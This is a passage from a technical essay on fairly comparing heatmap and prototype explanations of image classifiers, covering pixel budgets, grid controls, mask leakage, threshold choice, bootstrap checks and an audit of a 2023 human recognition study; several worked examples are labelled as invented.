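The control changes the shape of the revealed area and can also change which parts people see. Suppose a bird's eye has 20 pixels that score 10 each, and a wing in another cell has 800 pixels that score 0.5 each. The original heatmap ranks the eye first. On the grid, the wing's cell ranks first, with 400 points against 200 for the eye's. The control therefore measures the whole effect of resolution, including its effect on which parts people see.

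Researchers can also use PRP to give the prototype match a fine map. This makes four conditions: LRP and PRP at full resolution, LRP on the grid, and the upsampled similarity map. If the prototype explanation does better at both resolutions, coarseness can't be the reason for its advantage.

The closest published example is XRAI. It starts from the pixel scores of Integrated Gradients, divides the image into overlapping segments along visible edges, and adds segments in order of their average score. The pixel scores stay the same and only the grouping changes. On a ResNet50, this raised the result in a keep test from 0.575 to 0.749, close to Grad-CAM's 0.760. On Inception, the result rose from 0.601 to 0.720, above Grad-CAM's 0.703. Much of Grad-CAM's advantage over Integrated Gradients may therefore come from its connected regions. But XRAI's segments follow the edges of objects, which square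 cells don't, and the test matched file sizes rather than pixel counts.

### Coarse maps are easier to estimate

Some heatmap methods have a further reason to do better on a coarse grid. LIME and KernelSHAP run the model on many randomly masked copies of an image and work out each region's importance from the outputs. Each run is a query. Karakaya and Ercetin (2026), in *The Query Channel*, treat the explanation as a message that has to get through a noisy channel, one query at a time. If $k$ of $d$ regions matter, identifying them takes

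$$H = \log_2 \binom{d}{k}$$

bits. If a query supplies at most $C$ bits, then $T$ queries supply at most $TC$. When an explanation needs more bits per query than $C$, no algorithm can recover it reliably, however clever it is.

Specifying which 5 of 49 grid cells were chosen takes about 21 bits, while specifying which 5,018 of 50,176 pixels were chosen takes about 23,500 bits, even though both choices cover roughly a tenth of the image. At one bit per query, identifying the pixels would take over a thousand times as many queries as identifying the cells.

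Karakaya and Ercetin illustrate this with a photograph of an astronaut whose face is the important region. With 800 queries, they located the face on a map of about 60 regions but not on one of about 10,000 pixels. With 300 queries, the estimated map agreed well with the true one when it had far fewer than 150 regions, but the agreement largely disappeared as the number of regions approached and passed 300.

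This evidence comes from one photograph and an artificial model that adds up the brightness inside a rectangle around the face, plus some noise. A solid rectangle is also an easy target for a coarse map. The limits of 150 and 300 regions shouldn't be applied to real classifiers, though the trend probably holds. The trend doesn't affect LRP or ProtoPNet, which don't estimate their maps from masked queries. For LIME or RISE, a poor result at full resolution could mean too few queries, which researchers can check by doubling the number of queries and testing again.

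### What the outline gives away

A mask can reveal the class even without the pixels inside it. If a heatmap covers a giraffe exactly, viewers will recognise the long neck from the outline, and the coat pattern hardly matters. To measure this, a researcher can paint all the revealed pixels one flat colour and show the result to a separate group of viewers. Any recognition above the guessing rate comes from the shape of the revealed patches.

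Fine heatmaps probably leak more information through their shape than upsampled similarity maps do, because the smooth bump around a single cell looks much the same on a giraffe as on a bus. In a reveal study, this leakage could partly cancel the advantage of connected regions. A flat-colour test and the grid control together would show how large each effect is.

In *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods*, Rong, Leemann and colleagues (2022) directly measured how well a model can classify images from the choice of pixels alone. They trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 using only masks, black and white patterns showing which pixels a heatmap method ranked highest. With masks from a SmoothGrad version of Integrated Gradients, the network's accuracy reached almost 80%, compared with 85% for a network trained on the full images.

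They explain the effect with mutual information, written $I$, which measures in bits how much one quantity tells about another. Let $C$ be the class, $M$ the mask and $x'$ the altered image, with its filler. Then

$$I(x';C) = I(x';C \mid M) + I(M;C) - I(M;C \mid x').$$

The left side is the class information available to a network retrained on the altered images. The first term on the right is the part that comes from the pixel values, which is what the test should measure. The second is the class information in the mask's shape. The last is the class information the mask would add if the altered image were already known. With a plain grey filler, this last term is practically zero because the grey area reveals the mask, so it offsets almost none of the class information leaked by the mask's shape.

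The leak can make a good heatmap look bad. Suppose the task is to say whether an object is on the left or right of the image, and the heatmap always marks the object. Removing the marked pixels leaves a hole on the same side. A retrained network can still use the hole's position to answer correctly, so the heatmap scores poorly on the removal test.

Rong and colleagues reduce the leak with a filler that is harder to detect. They replace each removed pixel with a weighted average of its eight neighbours, with a weight of 1/6 for each direct neighbour and 1/12 for each diagonal one. If some neighbours were removed too, they solve the equations for all the removed pixels together. They then add a little random noise so that a network can't detect the averaging. Their test, ROAD ("remove and debias"), uses this filler and does not retrain the network.

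The new filler made the rankings of the eight heatmap methods much more consistent. With a fixed colour and retraining, the ranking from removing the most relevant pixels first was unrelated to the ranking from removing the least relevant first (rank correlation −0.01). With the new filler, the correlation was 0.61. Rankings with and without retraining also agreed better, with correlations of 0.84 and 0.94 instead of 0.15 and 0.09. Skipping retraining cut the time for one method from 65 minutes to 33 seconds.

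This filler is less suitable for a reveal study with people. At a 10% budget, it would have to fill in 90% of the photograph. Averaging between scattered pixels would produce a blurred but possibly recognisable version of the whole scene, while averaging around one solid patch would produce little more than a smear. This would give the speckled map a large advantage that it doesn't have with a grey fill.

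*Benchmarking the Attribution Quality of Vision Models* (2024) deletes patches chosen independently of the image, the class and the heatmap method, so the mask leaks no class information. The model is also trained on images with such holes. But this kind of test can't show anyone a method's top-ranked pixels, because the method doesn't determine the mask.

### Compressed file size as the budget

Instead of counting pixels, a study can limit the amount of data in the picture. Kapishnikov and colleagues do this with performance information curves:

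1. Blur the whole photograph.
2. Restore the original pixels that the heatmap ranks highest, for example the top 5%.
3. Save the result in WebP, a compressed image format, without loss of quality. Its file size divided by that of the original photograph, saved the same way, is the information level.
4. Run the classifier on the partly restored picture and record its output.
5. Repeat with more pixels restored, and for every photograph.
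6. Group the pictures by information level, compute the classifier's performance in each group, and measure the area under the resulting curve.

The curve has two versions. The accuracy information curve (AIC) plots the share of pictures that the classifier gets right. The softmax information curve (SIC) divides the probability of the class by its value for the intact photograph and plots the median ratio for each group, according to the survey *Looking deeper into interpretable deep learning in neuroimaging* (2023). The table shows some of the areas under these curves on ImageNet; larger is better.

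| Map | SIC, ResNet50 | SIC, Inception | AIC, ResNet50 | AIC, Inception |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| XRAI | 0.749 | 0.720 | 0.728 | 0.727 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.760 | 0.703 | 0.727 | 0.724 |
| Integrated Gradients, black and white baselines | 0.575 | 0.601 | 0.579 | 0.634 |
| Edges of the image | 0.473 | 0.403 | 0.552 | 0.514 |
| Random | 0.445 | 0.278 | 0.473 | 0.401 |
| Gradient × input | 0.315 | 0.298 | 0.392 | 0.409 |

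The random map does poorly, so the blurred background alone doesn't explain the good results. Kapishnikov and colleagues found a similar ranking of methods when they measured how well each map located the object. This is reassuring but not independent confirmation, because fitting the object tightly could improve a map's score on both measures.

File size is also a doubtful measure of what people can use. Gravel takes much more data per pixel to store than a white swan, so restoring a small patch of gravel could add more to the file than restoring the whole swan. Isolated sharp pixels in a blurred picture also add a lot of data, because each one interrupts a smooth area. At the same file size, a compact map might therefore reveal 12% of the pixels and a speckled one only 4%. Matching file sizes corrects the penalty on connected regions that Kapishnikov and colleagues object to, but it could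 increase the bias toward compact maps in tests with human viewers, who may already find solid regions easier.

A study with people would also need a control for the blurred background, since viewers may recognise a large object before the method restores any pixels.

### Counting object parts

A comparison can also use object parts instead of pixels, checking which parts each explanation marks as important. *FunnyBirds* (Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and Roth, 2023) introduced a dataset of computer-generated birds for this purpose, with 50 invented species that each have a different combination of beak, wings, feet, eyes and tail. Because the birds are artificial, researchers can render the same bird without its beak and measure how much the class score drops. The training images include birds with missing parts, so such images are familiar to the model.

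Explanations must first be converted into part scores. Hesse and colleagues do this with two "interface functions". One gives the importance of each part, and the other lists the parts that count as important.

For a heatmap, a part's importance is the sum of the pixel scores inside it, with a small margin for its edges. The part counts as important if it has at least $t$% of the map's total score. For ProtoPNet, each prototype of the class contributes its similarity times its weight only to the area inside its bounding box. A part counts as important if the boxes cover $t$% of its pixels.

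Suppose one prototype contributes 4 and its box covers the beak and eyes, while another contributes 3 and its box covers the beak and wings. If we ignore differences in size, the beak gets 4 + 3 = 7, the eyes get 4 and the wings get 3.

Hesse and colleagues set the threshold $t$ automatically, choosing the value that best balances two errors. If $t is too low, the list includes nearly every part, even those that don't matter, and if it is too high, the list misses parts that do. This is fairer than picking a cut-off by eye, but the same $t$ means a share of the total score for a heatmap and a share of a part's area for ProtoPNet.

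The three main scores range from 0 to 1. Completeness measures whether the list includes the parts that matter and leaves out the rest. Correctness compares the order of the part scores with the drop in class score when each part is removed. Contrastivity measures whether explanations for two different classes mark the parts that belong to each class. All the models in this table are based on a ResNet-50.

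| Explanation | Completeness | Correctness | Contrastivity | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated Gradients | 0.86 | 0.59 | 0.98 | 0.81 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.74 | 0.55 | 0.78 | 0.69 |
| RISE | 0.70 | 0.56 | 0.61 | 0.62 |
| ProtoPNet | 0.75 | 0.24 | 0.46 | 0.48 |

ProtoPNet's correctness score of 0.24 is worse than it looks, because the scale maps rank correlations from −1 to 1 onto 0 to 1, so 0.5 means no relation. Its score corresponds to an average correlation of −0.52, so the parts ProtoPNet's boxes marked as more important tended to matter less to the network. The heatmaps aren't impressive either, since Grad-CAM's 0.55 corresponds to a correlation of only 0.10.

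The standard boxes used in the interface are probably part of the problem. Of 1,000 ProtoPNet patches that Hesse and colleagues examined, 26.3% touched no part of the bird and 18.5% contained four or five of its five parts. A box around the whole bird gives every part the same score, so it can't rank them. The low score may therefore reflect the display as well as the network. Repeating the test with PRP maps would help separate the two effects.

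This measure also treats coarse maps differently than a recognition test does. Hesse and colleagues note that Grad-CAM and RISE tend to be less complete, possibly because the parts are small and the maps locate them poorly. A blob around a bird's head may be ideal for a human viewer, but it can't show whether the eye or the beak mattered.

Hesse and colleagues warn that comparing different types of explanation this way is "not absolutely fair", because there may be no single correct way to convert an explanation into part scores. One can try two or three reasonable conversions and see whether the ranking of the methods changes. The birds are also simpler than real ones, and few photographs come with outlines of every part.

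### Giving every explanation the same task

HIVE asks people the same question about each method but doesn't equalize how much of the image they see. In 19 studies with 50 participants each, Kim and colleagues tested Grad-CAM, ProtoPNet, ProtoTree and BagNet, a network that adds up evidence from small regions and so produces its own heatmap.

In the main task, participants chose among four predictions. The class names were hidden, and most of the tests used bird species, so that participants had to rely on the explanations rather than what they already knew. Guessing would be right 25% of the time.

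The table gives the results for birds. The last two columns separate photographs that the model classified correctly from those it got wrong.

| Explanation | Photographs per person | Right choices, model correct | Right choices, model wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 10 | 71.2% | 26.4% |
| ProtoPNet | 4 | 54.5% | not tested |
| BagNet | 10 | 45.6% | 32.0% |
| ProtoTree | 10 | 33.8% | not tested |

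Kim and colleagues report that participants were only about 40% accurate on the four-way choice. When the model was wrong, participants using Grad-CAM did barely better than chance. In a separate task that showed one prediction at a time, participants accepted 67.2% of the wrong predictions explained by Grad-CAM and 53.6% of those explained by ProtoPNet. A recognition test would not reveal this problem, because an explanation can make an object easy to recognise and still convince people of a wrong answer.

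Grad-CAM's lead over ProtoPNet is harder to interpret because the two displays differed in more than format. According to the supplementary material for *HIVE*, the researchers shuffled ProtoPNet's prototypes and removed its activation maps, similarity scores, weights and total evidence for each class, because they wanted to know what people themselves found similar. They put Grad-CAM's four heatmaps on a common colour scale, which preserved the differences in strength between classes. Grad-CAM's users could therefore pick the heatmap with the strongest colours, while ProtoPNet's users did not have the corresponding numbers.

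The workload also differed. ProtoPNet's users also had to rate how similar each prototype was to the matching part of the photograph, and their study took 13.6 minutes on average, compared with 6.9 for Grad-CAM. ProtoTree's users made only the last two decisions in the tree, because pilot participants found the full explanation overwhelming. Each simplification is reasonable, but together they mean that HIVE compares adapted displays of the four explanation methods, not the methods in their original form.

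Still, HIVE can test whether people see the resemblance a prototype explanation is based on, which a pixel ranking leaves out. Kim and colleagues found no significant relation between participants' similarity ratings and ProtoPNet's own scores. They also found almost no relation between how well a Grad-CAM map located the bird and participants' confidence in the prediction, so a good result on an automatic location test is a poor substitute for asking people.

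### Choosing what to match

If a study is meant to show which pixels people recognise, the explanations should be matched by pixel budget, preferably with the grid control. If it is meant to evaluate a finished product, they should be compared on a common task.

| Kind of matching | Holds equal | Leaves free | Question it suits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pixel count | Number of revealed pixels | Their arrangement, outline and level of detail | Which method helps people recognise an image from the smallest area? |
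| Pixel count on a common grid | Number of pixels and resolution | Which cells each method chooses | Which method finds the more recognisable regions? |
| Compressed file size | Amount of image data | Number of pixels, and how useful the data is to people | Which map preserves a classifier's answer with the least data? |
| Object parts | The list of parts to score | Area shown, and the conversion into part scores | Which explanation ranks the parts as the model does? |
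| Common task | The question and the possible answers | Amount and type of material, and time spent on it | Which finished display helps people more? |
| Model queries | Number of times a method runs the model | Resolution and appearance of the map | Which masking method gives the most reliable map for its cost? |

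## Checking whether the ranking holds at other budgets

A comparison at matched budgets shows which method did better at those budgets, but the ranking can differ at others. The table gives invented recognition rates for a heatmap and a prototype map of the same photographs.

| Share of image revealed | 2% | 5% | 10% | 17% | 30% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heatmap | 20% | 45% | 70% | 80% | 85% |
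| Prototype map | 10% | 35% | 68% | 88% | 92% |
| Heatmap's lead, in points | +10 | +10 | +2 | −8 | −7 |

The heatmap does better at budgets up to 10%, and the prototype map does better from 17%. If the curves are straight between the tested budgets, they cross at 11.4%. This could happen if the heatmap's first pixels cover a bird's eye and beak and the rest are scattered. The prototype map starts with one coarse patch, but at 17% it covers about eight grid cells, enough for a head and a wing. A researcher who tested only 10% or only 17% would correctly name the winner at that budget but miss the reversal.

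### Area scores depend on the range and spacing of budgets

The ranking by area under the curve can also depend on the range of budgets, even though the area uses every budget in that range. From 2% to 10%, the curve's mean height (the area divided by the width of the range) is 0.48 for the heatmap and 0.41 for the prototype map. From 2% to 30%, it is 0.71 for the heatmap and 0.73 for the prototype map.

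*Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) writes the area under an insertion curve, which tracks a model's output as pixels return to a blurred image, as a weighted average over the tested steps. The same can be done for recognition rates $r_i$ at budgets $b_1$ to $b_n$:

$$\bar r = \sum_{i=1}^{n} w_i r_i, \qquad w_i = \frac{b_{i+1}-b_{i-1}}{2(b_n-b_1)} \quad \text{for } 1<i<n.$$

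The first and last budgets have only one neighbour, so each one's weight is based on half the distance to that neighbour. In the example, the weights are about 5%, 14%, 21%, 36% and 23%. The 17% and 30% budgets together have 59% of the weight, and the prototype map leads at both.

Other weights are just as defensible. A plain average of the five rates gives 60.0% for the heatmap and 58.6% for the prototype map. On a logarithmic scale, where going from 2% to 4% counts as much as going from 15% to 30%, the mean heights are 0.58 and 0.55. The heatmap wins both times, although the prototype map won on a linear scale with the same ten numbers and the same range. An area score therefore still depends on a choice of budgets, through its range and spacing. The winner is certain to be the same for every choice only if one method leads at every budget.

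Sometimes no ranking is best at every budget. *For Those Who Believe in Faithfulness* (2026) looks for the ranking with the best possible area and shows that, under a monotonicity assumption, it also selects the best set of features at every size. In an invented example where that assumption fails, a budget of 5% reveals one part of a bicycle and 10% reveals two. People recognise the bicycle 60% of the time from the handlebars, 50% from one wheel, 80% from the handlebars and a wheel, and 90% from both wheels. A ranking that starts with the handlebars is best at 5%, but it can't include both wheels at 10%, because each picture has to contain all the pixels of the one before.

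Some heatmap methods also target a particular area. *Spatial Attention Noise Masking for Causally Sufficient Interpretability* (Formby, Wang and Smith, 2026) trains a network to mask its own input and pushes the mask's values towards a distribution with a mean of about 0.29, which corresponds to keeping roughly 29% of the image. The method in *What Pixels Are Enough?* adjusts the budget for each image, starting from 25%, and most of the pixels it keeps get the maximum score of 1. If such a mask keeps 20% of an image, a 5% budget means choosing among thousands of tied pixels, while a 20% budget would suit the method unusually well.

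### A skin-image study with 19 thresholds

The results of published comparisons also change with the cut-off. Aksoy (2025), in *Systematic Evaluation of Attribution Methods*, used seven heatmap methods to explain the same ResNet-18 on 500 skin images, 167 of which showed melanoma. Aksoy scaled each map from 0 to 1, cut it at 19 value thresholds from 0.05 to 0.95, and scored the remaining region against an outline of the lesion using intersection over union (IoU), the area the two regions share divided by the area they cover together.

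The table gives the average IoU at three thresholds and the area under the IoU curve. Four of the methods are versions of Integrated Gradients (IG).

| Method | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.7 | Area, 0.05 to 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| XRAI | 0.2784 | 0.2331 | 0.1483 | 0.1844 |
| LIME | 0.1565 | 0.1565 | 0.1565 | 0.1409 |
| SmoothGrad IG | 0.1980 | 0.1095 | 0.0536 | 0.1172 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.1856 | 0.1266 | 0.0671 | 0.1146 |
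| Blur IG | 0.1425 | 0.0785 | 0.0467 | 0.0979 |
| Guided IG | 0.1508 | 0.0788 | 0.0412 | 0.0968 |
| Vanilla IG | 0.0904 | 0.0422 | 0.0200 | 0.0606 |

LIME ranks fourth at a threshold of 0.3, second at 0.5 and first at 0.7. Its score is the same at all three, so it rises only because the other methods' scores fall. LIME assigns values to whole segments of the image, and all three thresholds evidently select the same segments.

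Those scores may fall simply because a higher threshold keeps fewer pixels. In an image where the lesion has 5,000 pixels, a region of 1,000 pixels can't have an IoU above 0.2, even if all of it lies inside the lesion. A region of 10,000 pixels that covers the whole lesion has an IoU of 0.5, even though half of it is healthy skin.

Aksoy's abstract claims that the choice of threshold alone can alter rankings by "over 200 percentage points". A ranking consists of places, not percentages, and the figure actually compares two scores of one method. Aksoy calculates

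$$\text{relative difference} = \frac{\text{area score} - \text{IoU}(\tau)}{\text{IoU}(\tau)},$$

where $\tau$ is the threshold. For vanilla IG, this is −32.9% at 0.3 and +202.7% at 0.7, a swing of 235.6 points. Its IoU fell by only 0.07 between the two thresholds, and it came last at both. The method with the largest swing therefore didn't change its rank at all. LIME's change in rank is much better evidence that the threshold matters.

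LIME's relative difference of −10% at all three thresholds is also an artefact. Aksoy doesn't divide the area by the width of the range, which is 0.9, so a constant IoU of 0.1565 gives an area of 0.1409, or 10% less. Dividing every area by 0.9 would remove this gap without changing the order of the methods.

Aksoy recommends the area score as a "threshold-free" measure. It prevents a researcher from picking one convenient threshold, but it averages results over 19 thresholds, and the maps still reveal different areas at each one. To match areas, one could keep the top 5%, 10% and 20% of pixels from every map and compute the IoU each time. All methods would then have the same highest possible IoU on each image at each percentage.

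The ranking also depends on lesion size. By area score, Blur IG is second on small lesions and sixth on large ones, while Grad-CAM rises from sixth to third. An average over all 500 images partly reflects how many large lesions the sample contains.

### How a fixed threshold created apparent progress

A similar problem affected research on weakly supervised object localisation, in which a network trained only with class labels has to find the object in a photograph. The usual method scales a heatmap from 0 to 1, keeps the pixels above a threshold and draws a box around them. Many papers used a threshold of 0.2 for every method. Choe, Oh and colleagues (2020) argue in *Evaluating Weakly Supervised Object Localization Methods Right* that this made later methods look better than they were.

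The baseline was class activation mapping (CAM), the forerunner of Grad-CAM. In a photograph of a duck, CAM scores the face highest. Two later methods spread the high scores over the body, so at the same threshold they can produce a larger box that fits the duck better. But lowering the threshold can enlarge CAM's box too. When Choe and colleagues gave each method its best threshold, the boxes fitted about equally well.

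They therefore proposed a score called MaxBoxAcc:

$$\text{MaxBoxAcc}(\delta) = \max_\tau \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N} \mathbf{1}\!\left[\text{IoU}\big(\text{box}_n(\tau), B_n\big) \ge \delta\right].$$

Here $\text{box}_n(\tau)$ is the box that threshold $\tau$ produces on image $n$, $B_n$ is the correct box, and $\delta$ is the minimum overlap that counts as a success, usually 0.5. The bracket is 1 for a success and 0 for a failure. For data with exact outlines instead of boxes, they use the area under a precision-recall curve, which also covers all thresholds.

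Choe and colleagues compared CAM with five later methods on three networks and three datasets. Earlier papers had reported an improvement from 49.4% to 62.3% on CUB, using a measure that also requires the predicted class to be correct. In the new comparison, CAM's average score was 63.8%, and the best later method scored only 0.2 points higher. The earlier papers had also used different training settings and different amounts of labelled data for tuning, so the threshold doesn't explain the whole difference. Choe and colleagues gave every method the same labelled images and 30 trials to find good settings.

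MaxBoxAcc still depends on a cut-off, $\delta$. As *A Realistic Protocol for Evaluation of Weakly Supervised Object Localization* (2024) notes, overlaps of 49.9% and 1% both count as failures when $\delta$ is 0.5. It cites a MaxBoxAcc of 98.45% on CUB, which suggests the problem is nearly solved, although the corresponding IoU was only 73.12%. *Evaluation for Weakly Supervised Object Localization* (2020), the extended version of the work by Choe and colleagues, describes a second version of the score that averages over $\delta$ values of 0.3, 0.5 and 0.7. This is less arbitrary than using one value, but the three values still have to be chosen.

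Giving each method its best cut-off wouldn't work in a recognition test, because people usually recognise more images as they see more pixels, so the best budget for nearly every method would be the whole image. In localisation, a box that is too large lowers the IoU, so the best threshold is somewhere in the middle.

### A ranking that partly held

Danese and colleagues compared methods at five pixel budgets, keeping the top 0.1%, 0.5%, 1%, 5% and 10% of each heatmap's pixels and measuring how much of those pixels' total score lay in a box around the defect or tumour. Their own method, WaFR, came first at all five budgets on both sets of industrial photographs. On sections of microscope slides, it came second or third when they included two methods that hadn't run on the largest images, but the difference from the leader was not statistically significant.

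A lead that holds from 0.1% to 10% is strong evidence that the result doesn't depend on one particular cut-off. The other methods can still change order, though. RISE, for example, was close behind WaFR at 0.1% but far behind on the full map. The test measures only location, not recognition.

### How to run the check

The following procedure works for recognition by people or by a model.

1. Choose the main budget before seeing any test results.
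2. Add at least two smaller and two larger budgets. For a main budget of 10%, these could be 2.5%, 5%, 20% and 40%.
3. At each budget, subtract the prototype map's recognition rate from the heatmap's rate for every image.
4. Plot these differences against the budget, with their average as a thicker line.
5. Resample the images and viewers to find out how uncertain the average is.
6. Report the budgets at which the average changes sign, even if the main budget has a clear winner.

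A pilot to choose the main budget needs its own images, separate from those in the main study. Choe and colleagues describe one paper in which researchers chose the threshold by looking at a few examples, and others in which they tuned their settings on the test set. Choe and colleagues collected 1,000 extra bird photographs to tune their own comparison, far more than a recognition study needs.

The difference for image $i$ at budget $b$ is

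$$d_i(b) = r_i^{\text{heatmap}}(b) - r_i^{\text{prototype}}(b),$$

where $r_i$ is the share of viewers who recognise the image. If eight of ten viewers recognise a woodpecker from the heatmap's pixels and five of ten others recognise it from the prototype map's, the difference is +0.3. Subtracting within each image prevents a few very easy or very hard photographs from swamping the comparison. If a model does the recognising, each difference from a single run is −1, 0 or +1.

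The plot of single images matters because the average can change sign even if the same method wins at every budget within each group of images. Suppose half the photographs show small objects and half show large ones. At a 5% budget, the heatmap leads by 20 points on small objects and trails by 4 on large ones, for an average lead of 8. At 17%, it leads by 2 on small objects and trails by 18 on large ones, for an average deficit of 8. Splitting the plot by object size would show that the heatmap is better for small objects and worse for large ones at both budgets. A reader who saw only the average might conclude instead that it is better for small budgets.

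Kuturin and colleagues compared their combined heatmap with a simple blob in the centre and found that the ranking reversed with the size of the edit. They scored how well each map ranked the edited pixels of a photograph above the rest. The heatmap scored higher on 58 images with small edits (0.336 to 0.290), but the blob scored higher on the eight images with the largest edits (0.925 to 0.743). Eight images are too few for a firm conclusion, but it makes sense that a central blob does well when the edit fills most of the picture.

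### How certain the sign is

Bootstrap resampling estimates how much the result would vary with other images and viewers. From 100 tested images, a computer draws 100 at random, allowing repeats. It draws viewers the same way within each group that saw the same assignment of images to methods, and keeps each viewer's answers together. It then recalculates the average difference at every budget. After 2,000 repetitions, the middle 95% of the results at each budget form the interval. Each repetition should use the same draw for all budgets, because their results depend on the same images.

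In the opening example, suppose there are 100 images and the difference between methods has a standard deviation of 30 points across images at each budget. Ignoring variation between viewers, the interval extends about 6 points on either side of the average. At 5%, the interval runs from +4 to +16, so the heatmap is ahead. At 10%, it runs from −4 to +8, so the winner is unclear. At 17%, it runs from −14 to −2, so the prototype map is ahead. Narrowing the interval to 2 points on either side would require about 865 images.

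The researcher should report that the heatmap does better at 5%, the prototype map does better at 17%, and the order changes somewhere in between. The interval around 10% doesn't show that the methods are equally good there. The researcher can also calculate the crossing point in each bootstrap repetition to get a range for the budget at which the order changes. If some repetitions have no crossing or more than one, the report should give the number of each.

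Keeping related images together can widen the intervals. Kuturin and colleagues found that resampling whole scenes instead of single edited images widened their intervals by 4.8% to 63.7% but didn't change the order of the methods. Danese and colleagues repeated their tests with related images grouped together, such as all photographs of one industrial part. In 94 of the 99 comparisons in their main table of results for high-resolution images, the grouping didn't change whether the difference was significant.

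Testing more budgets also makes it more likely that at least one difference will be significant by chance. Danese and colleagues use the Holm correction for their comparisons between methods, and it works for budgets too. With five budgets, the smallest p-value has to be below 0.05/5, the next below 0.05/4, and so on until one misses its threshold. Alternatively, one can formally test only the main budget and use the others only to describe the curve.

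If a model does the recognising, the check should also be repeated with a different filler for the removed regions. On an early version of their detector, Kuturin and colleagues filled these regions first with a blur and then with the average colour. The change of filler reversed whether their methods that score whole regions came out ahead or behind.

### What to report

To judge a comparison of heatmaps and prototypes, a reader needs the following details.

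- **Image size**, in pixels, after any cropping or resizing. Size can change the ranking. In a test by Danese and colleagues with similar numbers of model runs, HiPe, a method that searches an image region by region, put its top pixel on the target 99.9% of the time at 512 pixels per side and 3.6% of the time at 8,192. WaFR's results were 99.6% and 100%.
- **The budget for each method and image**, as the number of pixels viewers actually saw. This should include any floor or cap.
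- **The counting rule**, including whether the budget counts overlapping prototype regions once or several times, and whether it includes bounding boxes and training patches.
- **Ties and short maps**, with the rule for ordering equal scores and the number of images on which a method ran out of ranked pixels.
- **The reveal schedule**, including the size and duration of each step, the number of guesses allowed, and whether the same viewer saw an image at more than one budget.
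- **Unrecognised cases**, with the number of viewers who never recognised the image, the budget at which they stopped, and how the analysis counted them.
- **Excluded images**, such as those with wrong predictions or empty maps. In the study by Kuturin and colleagues, RISE scored 0.459 for locating edits, but only five of its 200 maps had any positive scores to evaluate. The score of their own combined map fell from 0.466 to 0.200 when every edit the detector missed counted as zero.
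- **The recognition rate at every tested budget**, with its interval and the number of images and viewers behind it, so that readers can calculate the area over a different range.

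## A worked audit: the 2023 comparison of LRP, occlusion and ProtoPNet

Dawoud and colleagues tested people's recognition of 102 photographs from 17 classes. Each round used one photograph and one method. The photograph appeared in 15 steps, four seconds apart, beginning with the pixels that the method ranked highest. Participants tried to name the class and could answer more than once. Seventy-six people registered on the website and completed 3,836 rounds, about 50 each. The 35 who filled in an optional survey were between 18 and 44 years old. About two thirds of them were men, and many had studied computer science and knew something about machine learning. They may not represent the general public, although the task did not require knowledge of machine learning.

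The study compared four rankings. Two came from LRP and occlusion heatmaps without their negative scores. The third came from the enlarged similarity map of ProtoPNet's best-matching prototype, and the fourth came from ClickMe maps, which were the human baseline. The study didn't include a random ranking, so it can't show how many of these photographs people would recognise from a random tenth of the pixels.

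### The caps

The number of pixels visible at the last step followed a different rule for each kind of map:

- With ClickMe, participants saw the area that its players had painted, however small it was.
- With LRP and occlusion, they saw 10% of the image, or the ClickMe area if that was larger.
- With ProtoPNet, they saw one sixth of every image.

The gap between the methods therefore changed from photograph to photograph, as these three invented cases show.

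| ClickMe area, which is also its cap | Cap for LRP and occlusion | Cap for ProtoPNet | ProtoPNet's cap divided by LRP's |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4% | 10% | 16.7% | 1.67 |
| 12% | 12% | 16.7% | 1.39 |
| 20% | 20% | 16.7% | 0.83 |

In the paper's photograph of a ferret, the ClickMe area was below 10% of the image, so LRP and occlusion showed up to 10% of the pixels. In a photograph of a water jug, the ClickMe area was above 10%, and the two heatmap methods showed pixels up to the size of that area. ProtoPNet showed up to one sixth of the pixels in both photographs. On photographs like the ferret, ProtoPNet's participants could therefore see two thirds more pixels than LRP's, although Dawoud and colleagues call the distribution of pixel counts comparable between the methods.

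### The results

In the table, a method "wins" an image if participants needed fewer pixels on average to recognise it with that method than with any other. The last column repeats the count without ClickMe.

| Method | Mean pixels | Mean tries | Recognition rate | Images won | Images won without ClickMe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ClickMe | 3,006.9 | 1.63 | 81% | 43 | – |
| LRP | 3,331.9 | 1.49 | 84% | 16 | 35 |
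| Occlusion | 3,146.1 | 1.49 | 75% | 29 | 50 |
| ProtoPNet | 4,662.3 | 1.55 | 88% | 14 | 17 |

Dawoud and colleagues also plotted recognition curves, in which LRP and occlusion reached 90% at about 6,500 pixels and ProtoPNet at about 9,000. Dawoud and colleagues describe this gap as less than 3.5% of the image's pixels, and the gap between the ProtoPNet and ClickMe means as 2.5%. Both gaps look small because they are percentages of the whole image, most of which nobody saw. Relative to the pixels participants did see, ProtoPNet's mean was 55% higher than ClickMe's and 40% higher than LRP's, and its 90% point was 38% higher than that of the heatmaps.

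The results also varied by class. LRP worked very well for aeroplanes, and occlusion did badly on rockets. Dawoud and colleagues looked for groups of participants or images that suited a particular method, with the idea of building a system to recommend a method to each user. They found none, but note that they had fairly few participants. The counts of images won by each method also need caution, because luck could easily decide which method won an image. If the rounds were spread evenly, each combination of image and method had only about nine.

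### Inferring the size of the pictures

Converting the caps into pixels requires the image size. The following estimate is inferred from the published percentages; Dawoud and colleagues do not report it.

The ProtoPNet and ClickMe means differ by 1,655.4 pixels. If that is 2.5% of the image, the image has about 66,200 pixels, or 257 by 257 if it is square. LRP's mean is 325 pixels above ClickMe's, which Dawoud and colleagues give as 0.5%. That implies about 65,000 pixels, or 255 by 255. The image size is most likely 256 by 256, or 65,536 pixels, because Linsley and colleagues scaled the ClickMe images to that size.

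At 224 by 224 pixels, the same two differences would be 3.3% and 0.6%. ProtoPNet's cap would be 8,363 pixels, so its curve could hardly reach 90% at 9,000. The third published percentage fits a 256 by 256 image less well, because the gap between 6,500 and 9,000 pixels is 3.8% of the image, slightly above the stated limit of 3.5%. But both 90% points are approximate, and the fit would be worse at 224 by 224, where the gap is 5%.

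The network probably processed a smaller version of the displayed picture, and the experimenters then enlarged the map to fit. Chen and colleagues' 7 by 7 maps come from inputs of 224 by 224 pixels, and an input of 256 by 256 would produce an 8 by 8 map. If a 7 by 7 map was enlarged, each of its 49 cells would cover about 1,337 displayed pixels.

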